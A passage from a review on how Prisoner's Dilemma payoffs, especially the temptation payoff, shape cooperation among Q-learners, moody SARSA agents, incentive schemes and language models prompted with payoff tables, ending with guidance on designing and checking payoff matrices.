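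The boundary's accuracy depends on what counts as cooperation. It scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would fill at least half the rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary, one agent exploits the other in many rounds, and win-stay, lose-shift itself leads to a round of mutual defection after each accident. The boundary therefore predicts when Q-learners stop mostly defecting much better than it predicts when they mostly cooperate. It is also less accurate when agents learn slowly and explore rarely. With learning and exploration rates both at 0.025, it scored 0.82, probably because the agents' behaviour had not settled even after 200 million rounds.

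### Plain and moody learners on a grid

Feehan and Fatima put two kinds of learner in the same population and found that only one kind responded much to the payoffs. Their 25 agents sat on a grid and played their immediate neighbours in runs of 10,000 rounds. In the payoff experiments, 13 of the agents used SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but updates with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest Q-value. The other 12 used a version of SARSA with a simulated mood.

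Mood is a number up to 100. It rises when an agent earns more than its recent average, after an adjustment for unequal payoffs between the agent and its partner. If an agent in a good mood (above 70) chooses to defect, it chooses again, mostly at random. A good mood therefore makes an agent cooperate more often than its Q-values alone would.

The main payoff experiment used nine matrices with K from 0.1 to 0.9. As K rose, the moody agents cooperated more with one another. The plain agents hardly changed until K reached 0.7, the same value at which the moody agents became easier to exploit.

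Feehan and Fatima changed only P and S. T is 52 and R is 51 in all nine matrices, so this experiment doesn't test temptation. From the lowest K to the highest, the cooperation gain R − P rises from 1 point to 18, and the exploitation loss P − S falls from 8 points to 1. The moody agents could have been responding to either change. In normalised terms, g also falls, from 1 to 0.06, but only because R − P rises.

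A second experiment did vary T, but it varied everything else too. Two of its seven matrices appear to contain errors. The table compares the K printed in the paper with the K calculated from the printed payoffs.

| T | R | P | S | Printed K | Calculated K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
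| 99 | 52 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 56 | 37 | 16 | 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In the second row, S is higher than P, so the game as printed is Chicken. If S were −0.6, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma with a K of exactly 0.5, so a minus sign may be missing from the table. But the paper describes these payoffs as lying between 0 and 1, and it's unclear which version the agents played.

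Feehan and Fatima conclude from this experiment that moody agents react more strongly when the payoffs are large. This is plausible because a payoff 20 points above average can push an agent's mood from neutral to good in a single round, while one 0.2 above average barely changes it. But the evidence is weak because the large matrices are not multiples of the small ones. In the last row, g and l are both 0.01, compared with 0.125 in the third row, so a difference in results between these rows could come from the size of the payoffs or from the incentives.

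Both kinds of agent also behaved in ways that limit what can be learned from their reactions. With the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, plain agents playing each other both defected in 95 per cent of interactions, so a harsher matrix could hardly increase defection. The moody agents quickly reached the highest possible mood and stayed there, so nearly every attempt to defect led to an almost random choice. When all the agents were moody, the four outcomes were about equally common, as they would be if every agent tossed a coin. Feehan and Fatima (2024), in *I don’t want to play with you anymore*, later let similar agents drop partners they disliked, but used only the traditional matrix.

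### Why the studies disagree

Zheng and colleagues review a study of neural-network agents in which raising δ spread cooperation until every agent cooperated. The payoff parameter b, which they call the temptation factor, had little effect. In other studies, a small change in the payoffs ends cooperation. The agents in these studies differ in how patient they are, how much they explore and what they observe, and any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

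Patience is the obvious explanation, but it can't be the whole one. If δ is far above the minimum needed for cooperation, a somewhat higher T will still leave that minimum below δ. Similarly, T had little effect on the risk of cooperating in long repeated games. In two-player games with b = 0.2, the review reports high cooperation only when agents have a high δ and a low learning rate, which preserves past experience. However, Weng and Lee set δ at 0.99 and still found conditions in which the payoffs mattered a great deal.

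How much the payoffs matter can depend on how much the agents explore. Weng and Lee simulated 900 agents on a grid, all using the same neural network, and raised g and l together from 0.1 to 0.4. With little exploration, most agents kept cooperating even under the harsher payoffs, but with more exploration, cooperation fell rapidly as the payoffs got harsher. A researcher who ran only the low-exploration version could reasonably report that the payoffs hardly matter.

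The best evidence concerns what agents observe, because Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, changed that and nothing else. Their two agents played with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + b and S = −b. δ was 0.9, the learning rate 0.1 and ε 0.01 throughout. Each agent saw just one player's last move:

- When both agents saw their own last move, they cooperated steadily up to b = 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.32 they ended up in either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on how they started. Above 0.32 they always defected.
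- When both saw their partner's last move, cooperation was unstable even at small values of b and showed no clear dependence on it, until defection took over at higher values.
- When one saw its own move and the other saw its partner's, so that both watched the same player, they switched back and forth between long spells of cooperation and defection. At b = 0.3 they cooperated about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when each saw its own move.

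Raising b from, say, 0.2 to 0.35 therefore ends cooperation between agents of one kind but has a much less regular effect on agents of another, although all are equally patient and explore equally often. Remembering both moves might help further. For agents that do, Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary implies a limit of about b = 0.44 at the same δ and ε, though they tested it only with much more exploration.

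Other studies kept the payoffs fixed and also found that what agents know affects how much they cooperate. Weng and Lee told their agents how far training had progressed and how much everyone was exploring, and the agents sustained cooperation better as exploration increased. Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners and remember one previous move. Telling them who the partner was cut mutual cooperation to below 30 per cent, apparently because defectors could seek out unconditional cooperators. When agents could see five or ten previous moves, knowing the partner's identity made no significant difference.

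In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) varied the number of neighbours from 1 to 12 in a population of 2,500 Q-learners, with b fixed at 0.1. Each agent observed how many of its neighbours had cooperated. With one neighbour, agents cooperated only when they explored. Cooperation was most common with three neighbours and declined with more. Ku and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information, since an agent with 12 neighbours has 13 states to learn about. But having more neighbours also means having more partners, which could weaken cooperation on its own.

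Patience, exploration and observation all seem to affect how much the payoffs matter, and they probably interact. These results don't isolate the effect of temptation, because increasing either b or Weng and Lee's measure of harshness raises g and l together. Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations do include games that differ only in T after rescaling, at several levels of patience and exploration, but they don't vary what the agents observe.

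### Incentives that depend on the units

Some researchers let agents reward or penalise one another, which can make cooperation worthwhile even in a single round. The size of these incentives then has to suit the size of the payoffs. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the payoffs change during training but the game stays the same. They multiplied the payoffs 0, −1, −2 and −3 by a factor that grew, shrank or jumped over 4,000 training periods. In a fourth schedule, the factor rose and fell repeatedly, and they added a small constant.

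In MATE, one of the methods Altmann and colleagues tested, agents acknowledge good treatment by exchanging tokens of a fixed value. They calculate that the token must be worth at least the larger of P − S and (T − R)/3. For their matrix these are 1 and 0.33, so a token worth 1 is just enough. In the schedule where payoffs grow steadily, they end up five times as large, and cooperation breaks down with the token still worth 1 when it would have to be worth 5.

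The same formula implies that changing T barely affects this method. With the other payoffs fixed, T would have to rise from 0 to above 2 before the agents needed a larger token, but the efficiency condition fails once T reaches 1. Multiplying every payoff by five leaves g and l unchanged, yet it does far more damage than any rise in T that the usual definition of the repeated game permits.

Another method, LIO, has agents learn how large an incentive to offer. It produced high cooperation with the original payoffs but much less with rescaled ones. A third method, which penalises agents for unequal earnings, failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma at both scales. Rescaling did not affect plain learners with no incentives, because Altmann and colleagues converted each period's total rewards to a standard average and spread before the agents learned from them. This conversion makes learning independent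 of the units but doesn't give the agents a reason to cooperate.

The units can also decide whether a mathematical guarantee applies. Sun, Pieroth and colleagues, in *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma with Paid Incentives*, studied agents that pay for the incentives they offer out of their own earnings. The agents gradually adjust both their payments and their probability of cooperating in whichever direction increases their expected earnings. If both start out alike, they are certain to reach lasting mutual cooperation when

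**learning rate × (R − S)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1**

This condition does not include T, because an agent that is already cooperating decides whether to pay more based on what it would lose if its partner defected, which is R − S. The partner's temptation affects how large the payment must become, but when the condition holds, payments keep growing for as long as they are needed. The condition does depend on the scale of the payoffs. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3 and a δ of 0.99, the learning rate must be at least 0.005. Dividing the payoffs by ten would raise this minimum to 0.05.

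Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a method whose incentives grow and shrink with the payoffs. An agent that has done well reports its payoff to its neighbours, and they reply with the difference between their own average payoff and the reported one. When one player exploits the other, this transfer swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with S and the cooperator with T. DRIVE sustained cooperation under all the payoff schedules, apart from brief dips when the payoffs came close to zero. It also reverses the usual effect of temptation, since a higher T now benefits the exploited player. However, the swap depends on honest reports, because a defector that doesn't report its payoff keeps T. The higher T is, the more the defector gains in that round by not reporting.

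## Language models shown a payoff table

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Researchers write a prompt containing the rules, the payoff table and the record of earlier rounds, and the model replies with a move. It can therefore use T from the first move, whereas an agent that learns from rewards finds out about T by receiving it. The model doesn't learn during the game as a Q-learner does, so it bases its moves only on its original training and the prompt.

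The temptation payoff, T, can influence a language model even if its partner never cooperates. But the model receives the payoffs as text, so the size of the numbers and the words around them can also affect its choice, even when the incentives are the same.

Some models treat the payoff table as an arithmetic problem. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied the written reasoning of a fairly small DeepSeek model in 250 repeated games. Before choosing, the model typically reviewed past moves, guessed its partner's strategy and calculated expected payoffs. In one 30-round game against a partner that always cooperated, it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23. Defecting is the best reply to such a partner because it earns the temptation payoff every round.

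### One game at ten scales

Most of the evidence on payoffs and language models concerns the scale of the whole table. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had two copies of the same model play each other for ten rounds. They described a criminal interrogation in the prompt, listed the penalty for each outcome, told the model to minimise its total penalty and stated the number of rounds.

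Han and colleagues used basic penalties of 0 for defecting on a cooperator (T), 2 each for mutual cooperation (R), 6 each for mutual defection (P) and 10 for cooperating with a defector (S). Treating these penalties as negative payoffs makes g 0.5 and l 1. They multiplied all four by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, and tested five commercial models with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each copy of a model received a one-line persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and did not see its partner's. They ran ten games for every combination, 10,000 in total.

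All five models changed how often they cooperated when every payoff was multiplied by the same number. Theory predicts the same behaviour at all ten scales, because the multiplication only changes the unit. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves at six of the scales, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | Gap (points) |
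|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 37 | 45 | 44 | 40 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 64 | 58 | 63 | 65 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 87 | 77 | 75 | 68 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 46 | 42 | 42 | 41 | 10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 82 | 81 | 88 | 87 | 64 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger, although its cooperation rate dropped to 65 per cent at a scale of 100. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Gemini's cooperation peaked at a scale of 0.25 and then declined unevenly, and Claude's dipped at small scales before recovering. The average across models varied by only 15 points because changes in different directions partly cancelled out.

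These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. When Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels at random, gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared. They also repeated the Gemini games at four scales, and the new rates were within 4 points of the old ones.

For most of the models, the effect appeared in the first round, when they had seen only the prompt and none of their partner's moves. Grok's cooperation rate in that round varied by 76 percentage points across the scales. The scale must therefore affect how the models respond to the prompt itself.

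### Personas that work backwards

The scale also changed the personas' effect on cooperation. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. A negative number means the model cooperated more often with the selfish persona.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
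| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, no penalty in the table exceeds 1, and all five models cooperated more when given the selfish persona. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini behaved as their personas suggested, GPT's persona had almost no effect, and Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when given the selfish persona.

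Across all scales, Qwen cooperated 80 per cent of the time as a selfish player and 7 per cent as a cooperative one, so its overall rate of about 44 per cent is an average of two extremes. Han and colleagues suspect the interrogation story caused this reversal, since a "cooperative" prisoner might cooperate with the police. That could well explain the results for Qwen and Grok, but it doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the payoffs were small.

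The results also differed between prompt languages. Grok's rate varied by 86 points across the scales in English, while Qwen's varied by only 8 in French. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the model to maximise its reward, so these differences may reflect that contradiction as much as the languages themselves.

### Why a change of scale is not a change in temptation

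The penalty for successfully exploiting a partner was zero, so multiplying the payoffs left T the same in every prompt while the other three numbers grew. The temptation gain rose from 0.02 at the smallest scale to 2,000 at the largest, but the cooperation gain and the exploitation loss rose in the same proportion. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when only the temptation gain changes.

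GPT and Grok defected less at larger scales, which counts against the idea that models respond mainly to the raw size of the temptation gain. Models that did so should have defected more as the scale increased.

The language models also behave differently from populations whose members copy successful neighbours. Han and colleagues calculated that in a population of 100 choosing among four strategies by the Fermi rule, the long-run share of always defect would rise from 27 per cent at the smallest scale to 100 per cent at the largest. Among the language models, the share of players whose moves most resembled always defect fell from 44 to 28 per cent.

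Nor do the results look like a copy of human behaviour, since people in the laboratory generally don't react much to the scale of the payoffs. Han and colleagues offer four possible explanations:

- The story and the persona don't grow with the payoffs, so they may carry more weight when the numbers are small.
- Models break text into short chunks, and they split fractions differently from whole numbers.
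- Companies train their models differently to follow instructions.
- Models may have picked up a distorted version of how people react to high stakes.

A small test on Gemini rules out the simplest version of the second explanation. Writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points. Removing the story or the persona would test the first explanation, but Han and colleagues haven't done this yet.

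Other features of the design limit how far the results apply. The games had a known last round, so the results may not carry over to games with an uncertain end. Each model played only against itself, so two copies with the same tendencies could reinforce each other. Several of the models were small, cheap versions, and more capable ones may behave differently.

### The earlier study with three scales

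Huynh and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, had tried the idea in December 2025 with scales of 0.1, 1 and 10. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese.

Huynh and colleagues list the basic payoffs as 10-6-2-0, but these numbers were penalties that the models were supposed to minimise, and the option they call defection is the one that reduces a player's penalty. The models therefore played the same game as in the 2026 study, with g = 0.5 and l = 1. Those two values are swapped in Axelrod's 5-3-1-0 game, so results from the two games are not directly comparable.

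The three models again responded differently. GPT-4o defected more as the payoffs shrank, Mistral Large defected more as they grew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Huynh and colleagues suggest that Claude sometimes misread the task. With Vietnamese prompts and the smallest payoffs, its choices seemed aimed at collecting penalties instead of avoiding them. If so, some of the apparent effects of payoff size may come from misunderstanding the game.

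The later study supports the main finding that models react to scale in different directions, but it also shows that testing only three scales can mislead. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation fell from 79 per cent at a scale of 0.01 to 68 per cent at 1,000. Its results at 0.1, 1 and 10 alone (69, 77 and 75 per cent) would suggest that larger payoffs slightly increase cooperation.

### Telling a model how similar its partner is

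Raising T in a one-shot game can't make many current models defect more, because they already defect every time. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that all six models they tested consistently defected in a one-shot game with payoffs of 3-2-1-0.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, got many models to cooperate in that game by telling each one how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. The stated similarity ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. If your partner usually makes the same choice as you, your choosing to cooperate is a sign that your partner will too. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate, because your choice doesn't cause your partner's.

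Kundu and colleagues derived the similarity at which cooperation should begin. Suppose both players would normally defect, and let s be the probability that the partner follows if one player switches to cooperation. Defecting earns P. Switching earns R with probability s and S otherwise, so it pays when

**s > (P − S)/(R − S)**

With payoffs of 3-2-1-0, the threshold is 50 per cent.

Six of the nine models followed this pattern fairly well. They always defected at 0 per cent similarity, cooperated more as it rose, and reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash switched most sharply when Kundu and colleagues allowed it more reasoning. Of the other three models, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity but not at all at 100.

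To test whether the switching point depends on the payoffs, Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 or 7 extra points whenever the partner cooperated. They tried this with five of the models. The first change turns 3-2-1-0 into 6-5-1-0, and the second turns it into 10-9-1-0. By the formula, the threshold falls to 20 per cent and then to about 11 per cent. (Kundu and colleagues give 10 per cent for the second game, which would require R to be 10.)

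Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 adjusted much as predicted, cooperating almost every time once similarity reached 10 to 30 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini kept defecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 began cooperating at lower levels of similarity than before, but still cooperated less when similarity was very high. The match with the predictions is approximate because Kundu and colleagues collected only ten answers per setting.

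These changes raise T and R by the same amount, so the temptation gain stays at 1 point. The cooperation gain rises from 1 point to 4 and then to 8, which reduces both g and l. The results are good evidence that the benefits of cooperation affect some models' choices, but they aren't evidence about the effect of temptation.

Kundu and colleagues found no noticeable difference when they multiplied 3-2-1-0 by 3 or by 10. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who found the largest changes among payoffs smaller than these. Kundu and colleagues also left out the interrogation story and the personas, either of which might make a model react to scale.

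Even the models that followed the formula could be easy to mislead. When Kundu and colleagues described the partner as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. When they told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores.

### What a test of temptation would need

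None of these studies changes T while holding the other payoffs fixed. Kundu and colleagues' theory makes a prediction about T, but their games couldn't test it.

The formula above covers players who start from mutual defection. Players who start from mutual cooperation face a different comparison. Staying earns R, while switching to defection earns P if the partner follows and T if not. Cooperation is stable when

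**s ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)**

This is the grim-trigger threshold, with similarity in place of the discount factor. In every game that Kundu and colleagues used, g equals l, so the two thresholds are the same. In a game with R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both thresholds are 33 per cent at T = 4. At T = 5, the threshold for keeping mutual cooperation rises to 50 per cent, while the one for leaving mutual defection stays at 33 per cent.

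The effect of T should therefore depend on how a model reasons about a partner who doesn't make the same choice. According to Kundu and colleagues, models that did this calculation usually assumed that such a partner would defect. On that assumption, the model never receives T, so raising T should make no difference. But in at least one answer, Gemini 3 Flash used (T − R)/(T − P), which depends on T. An experimenter could distinguish the two ways of reasoning by raising T from 4 to 5 and checking whether the model starts cooperating only at a higher similarity.

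Repeated games are the other obvious setting, because models do cooperate in them. The games would need an uncertain ending to compare the results with the usual thresholds. They would also need a range of values for T, since a model that calculates might ignore most increases in T and then change its behaviour abruptly when T crosses a threshold.

### How far wording and layout can move cooperation

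An experimenter would also have to separate the effect of T from the effect of the prompt. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) fixed the payoffs at 5-3-1-0 and changed only how they presented the information. They ran 30 games for each version of the prompt, with two copies of a model playing each other for ten rounds per game.

They gave the models a persona focused on maximising long-term payoff, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. In a second set of comparisons, they described the game in standard, moral or risk-related terms. In a third, they presented the earlier rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The table below shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

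| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75* | 78* | 36* | 8* |
| Description of the game | 19* | 3* | 9 | 9* |
| Layout of earlier rounds | 6* | 3 | 14 | 1 |

Playing against a copy of itself, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when its persona was written as prose and 23 per cent when it was written as a bulleted list with nearly the same content. Part of this gap came from the two copies reacting to each other. Against four opponents with fixed strategies, the change of format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by an average of 27 percentage points.

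By comparison, raising T lowered people's cooperation by at most about 11 points on average in Gächter and colleagues' main experiments. If temptation affects language models about as much as it affects people, a careless change of format could easily hide the effect or produce a false one. The largest differences in the table probably overstate the typical effect of presentation, because Ye and colleagues picked them from several comparisons. Even so, describing the game differently changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points.

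Keeping the prompt identical at every value of T would remove this confusion, but the effect of T could still depend on the persona or the layout. Han and colleagues found that the effect of a persona could reverse when the payoffs changed. An experimenter would therefore need to repeat the whole series of T values with several prompts. If cooperation fell by a similar amount with every prompt as T rose, the higher temptation payoff would be the likely cause.

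### Could a model recognise 5-3-1-0?

Axelrod's payoffs appear in decades of books, papers and software, so a language model's training data probably includes them many times. Given 5-3-1-0 in a prompt, the model might recall that tit-for-tat won the tournaments, or that the textbook answer is to defect, without working through the incentives. Changing T from 5 to 5.5 would then both raise the temptation gain and replace a famous matrix with an unfamiliar one.

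Models clearly already know something about the game. In the answer where Gemini 3 Flash used (T − R)/(T − P), it called the two moves A0 and A1 but wrote the formula in the standard letters researchers use. It may have been recalling the grim-trigger threshold from a textbook on repeated games. The answer shows that the model knew the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not that it knew any particular payoffs.

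Kundu and colleagues also described the game without payoffs, giving only each player's ranking of the outcomes. The models filled in their own numbers, usually 3-2-1-0 or a rescaled version. They may have remembered these values, but they could also have got them by numbering the four outcomes from worst to best. Recall would be a much better explanation if the models had filled in 5-3-1-0, because a ranking gives no reason to make the gap between the top two payoffs twice as large as the gap between the bottom two.

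A direct test would compare Axelrod's matrix with a disguised version of the same game. Multiplying each payoff by 3 and adding 2 turns 5-3-1-0 into 17-11-5-2, which has the same g and l but is unlikely to be familiar. Scale also affects models' choices, so a difference between those two matrices wouldn't prove that familiarity was the cause. The experimenter would need to vary T in both, for example using 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 in the familiar version and 14, 15.5, 17 and 18.5 in the disguised one. If cooperation jumped or dropped at exactly 5 in the first series but changed smoothly through 17 in the second, the cause would probably be familiarity with Axelrod's matrix. If the two series had the same shape, familiarity would matter much less.

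Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 games with each model, at a total cost of about $4 to $67 per model at list prices.

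## How to choose and report a matrix

Suppose an experimenter wants to test whether raising only the temptation payoff reduces cooperation in a repeated game. The simplest way to design the payoffs is to choose g and l first, and then the actual numbers. Here g is the temptation gain and l is the exploitation loss, both relative to the cooperation gain.

### From g and l to points

1. Choose g and l to suit the question. To change temptation alone, the experimenter keeps l at 0.5, its value in Axelrod's matrix, and varies g. Each round has a 0.5 chance of leading to another, so δ is 0.5. At that δ, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if g is 1 or less, and with l at 0.5 it is risk dominant only if g is 0.5 or less. The experimenter picks 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2, so that one value lies below both limits, one between them and one above both.
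2. If the design needs the efficiency condition, check that 1 > g − l. The largest g − l here is 0.7, so all three games pass.
3. Form the normalised payoffs, T = 1 + g, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −l. T is then 1.2, 1.7 or 2.2, and S is −0.5.
4. Convert to convenient units by multiplying every payoff by one positive number and adding another. Multiplying by 10 and adding 5 gives whole numbers, none of them negative.

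| g | T, R, P, S in points | Grim-trigger threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Mutual cooperation at δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17, 15, 5, 0 | 0.17 | 0.41 | Equilibrium, risk dominant |
| 0.7 | 22, 15, 5, 0 | 0.41 | 0.55 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant |
| 1.2 | 27, 15, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.63 | Not an equilibrium |

T rises in equal steps of 5 points. If cooperation falls by about the same amount at each step, people are probably responding to the size of the temptation gain. If it falls much more between 22 and 27, they may be responding to the loss of the cooperative equilibrium. With only three values, an experimenter can't reliably tell a jump from a smooth curve. Doing so requires more values on each side of the threshold.

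In these units Axelrod's payoffs are 25-15-5-0. The experimenter leaves them out because δ = 0.5 is exactly the grim-trigger threshold for them, where a player does equally well by cooperating or defecting.

### Three ways to raise temptation

The design above raises T alone. Researchers can also raise T and S together, or use a family of games in which one number sets several payoffs. The table starts from 5-3-1-0 and raises T to 5.4 in each of these ways. The last row uses the family S = 5 − T, so S falls as T rises.

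| Change | T, R, P, S | g | l | K | g − l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Raise T alone | 5.4, 3, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| Raise T and S equally | 5.4, 3, 1, 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Raise T, lower S equally | 5.4, 3, 1, −0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.5 |

Raising T alone is the best choice for a study of temptation because it keeps the cooperation gain and the exploitation loss fixed. It also lowers K, and some researchers may object that the whole game has become less favourable to cooperation, but that is part of the effect of a higher temptation payoff.

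Raising T and S equally keeps K and the risk-dominance threshold fixed. It suits a study of whether greed or fear matters more, because it increases greed and reduces fear by the same amount. However, it can make defection less attractive to a player who doubts that the partner will cooperate. If the player puts the chance of cooperation at one in four, raising both payoffs by 0.4 points lowers the expected gain from defecting from 1.25 points to 1.05, whereas raising T alone increases it to 1.35. The increase must also be less than half a point to satisfy the efficiency condition.

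Lowering S by as much as T rises keeps g − l fixed, so the efficiency condition (2R > T + S) still holds however high T goes. A researcher can use matrices built this way to study harsher dilemmas in general, but cannot attribute a fall in cooperation to temptation, because the lower S could also have caused it.

In other families, T may even move in the opposite direction to g. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) fixes T − R and P − S at 1 and makes the dilemma weaker by increasing R − P. Reducing R − P instead, by subtracting 0.5 from both T and R in 5-3-1-0, gives 4.5-2.5-1-0. T falls, but g rises from 1 to 1.33 and l from 0.5 to 0.67. Cooperation would probably rise with T in this family, so a reader might wrongly conclude that temptation encourages cooperation.

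### Varying one index at a time

To vary g and l separately, a researcher can fix R and P and calculate the other two payoffs:

- T = R + g(R − P)
- S = P − l(R − P)

With R = 4 and P = 2, setting g and l each to 0.5 or 1 gives four games: 5-4-2-1, 6-4-2-1, 5-4-2-0 and 6-4-2-0. Comparing games with the same S shows the effect of temptation at two levels of exploitation loss. The 6-4-2-1 game is Axelrod's matrix with one point added to every payoff.

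Mengel's percentages need a different calculation. With R fixed, the researcher finds P first, because S depends on it:

- P = R(1 − EFF)
- S = P(1 − RISK)
- T = R/(1 − TEMPT)

In Gächter and colleagues' eight games, R is 500. P is 200 when EFF is 0.6 and 400 when EFF is 0.2. With RISK at 0.55, S is 90 when P is 200 and 180 when P is 400. With RISK at 0.9, S is 20 when P is 200 and 40 when P is 400. T is 600 when TEMPT is one sixth and 800 when TEMPT is three eighths.

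The efficiency condition is hardest to meet in the game with the highest T and the highest S, so a researcher should check that game first. Here that game narrowly meets the condition, but if the lower RISK value had been 0.5, S would have been 200 and the game would not have met it.

Before choosing the payoffs, the researcher has to decide which indices the experiment will vary independently, because a set of matrices that separates the percentages doesn't separate g and l.

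Sometimes the quantity to hold fixed depends on both the payoffs and the length of the game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked why people cooperate more in longer games. A longer game is harder to reason through backward from the end, but also makes cooperation more valuable. They compared two games of different lengths with the same basin of attraction of always defect, and first-round cooperation was similar in both. That suggests the value of cooperation matters more to initial choices than the difficulty of reasoning backward.

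For a game with a known number of rounds H, comparing grim trigger with always defect gives a basin of

**l/(l + H − 1 − g)**

With Axelrod's payoffs and four rounds, this measure of the risk of cooperating is 0.2. Extending the game to eight rounds reduces it to 0.08, but also lowering S to −2 brings it back to 0.2. A researcher could compare the four-round game with the eight-round game that has the lower S to change the length without changing the risk.

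### Checks for different kinds of player

In repeated games with people, the most useful check is to test values of T on both sides of a threshold and give participants time to learn. In 2011, Dal Bó and Fréchette observed that cooperation declined where it could not be an equilibrium, and an experimenter who stopped after one match might miss most of that decline. Every treatment in Dal Bó and Fréchette's later survey had at least seven matches.

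In one-shot games, some participants should play a single game and others several, since the temptation effect appeared only among people who had seen several games. The second group shouldn't learn any results until the end. A researcher who has already run the several-game version can analyse each person's first game separately, provided the order was random. Similarly, when Dal Bó and Fréchette combined experiments, they kept only the data from before participants' first change of treatment.

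In experiments with people, a rescaled copy of a matrix can test two different things. If the experimenter multiplies the points by ten and makes each point worth a tenth as much money, only the displayed numbers change. If each point keeps its value, the stakes also become ten times larger.

With learning agents, a researcher should also run two rescaled copies of the simulation. The first multiplies the payoffs, starting Q-values and any fixed incentives by the same factor. If an ε-greedy agent with a Q-table makes different moves than in the original run, despite using the same random numbers, the program probably contains an error. The second multiplies only the payoffs, which shows how much the result depends on the other settings.

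A shifted copy of the matrix, with the same constant added to every payoff, helps locate the cause because it keeps the differences between payoffs the same. If a result changes with the scale but not with the shift, the likely cause is something of fixed size, such as a token or a softmax temperature. A shift can still matter if the researcher tuned incentives to the absolute level of rewards, as Altmann and colleagues point out. These checks are also useful outside simulations, where Altmann and colleagues expect noisy sensors, worn hardware and new specifications to change the size of rewards.

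For populations that copy successful neighbours, the right check depends on the copying rule:

- If players copy the highest scorer on a grid, test T on both sides of each critical value and avoid exact ties.
- If players use the Fermi rule, rescale the payoffs with the noise held fixed. The rise in always defect in Han and colleagues' population model appeared under all 80 combinations of other settings they tried.
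- If some players have many more neighbours than others, add a constant to every payoff.

*Relationships between dilemma strength and fixation properties in coevolutionary games* reports that, once a modeller fixes the two scaled strengths, the chance that one strategy takes over is fairly robust to the choice of R and P. Because it is not fully robust, there is good reason to run at least one copy of the model with a different R and P.

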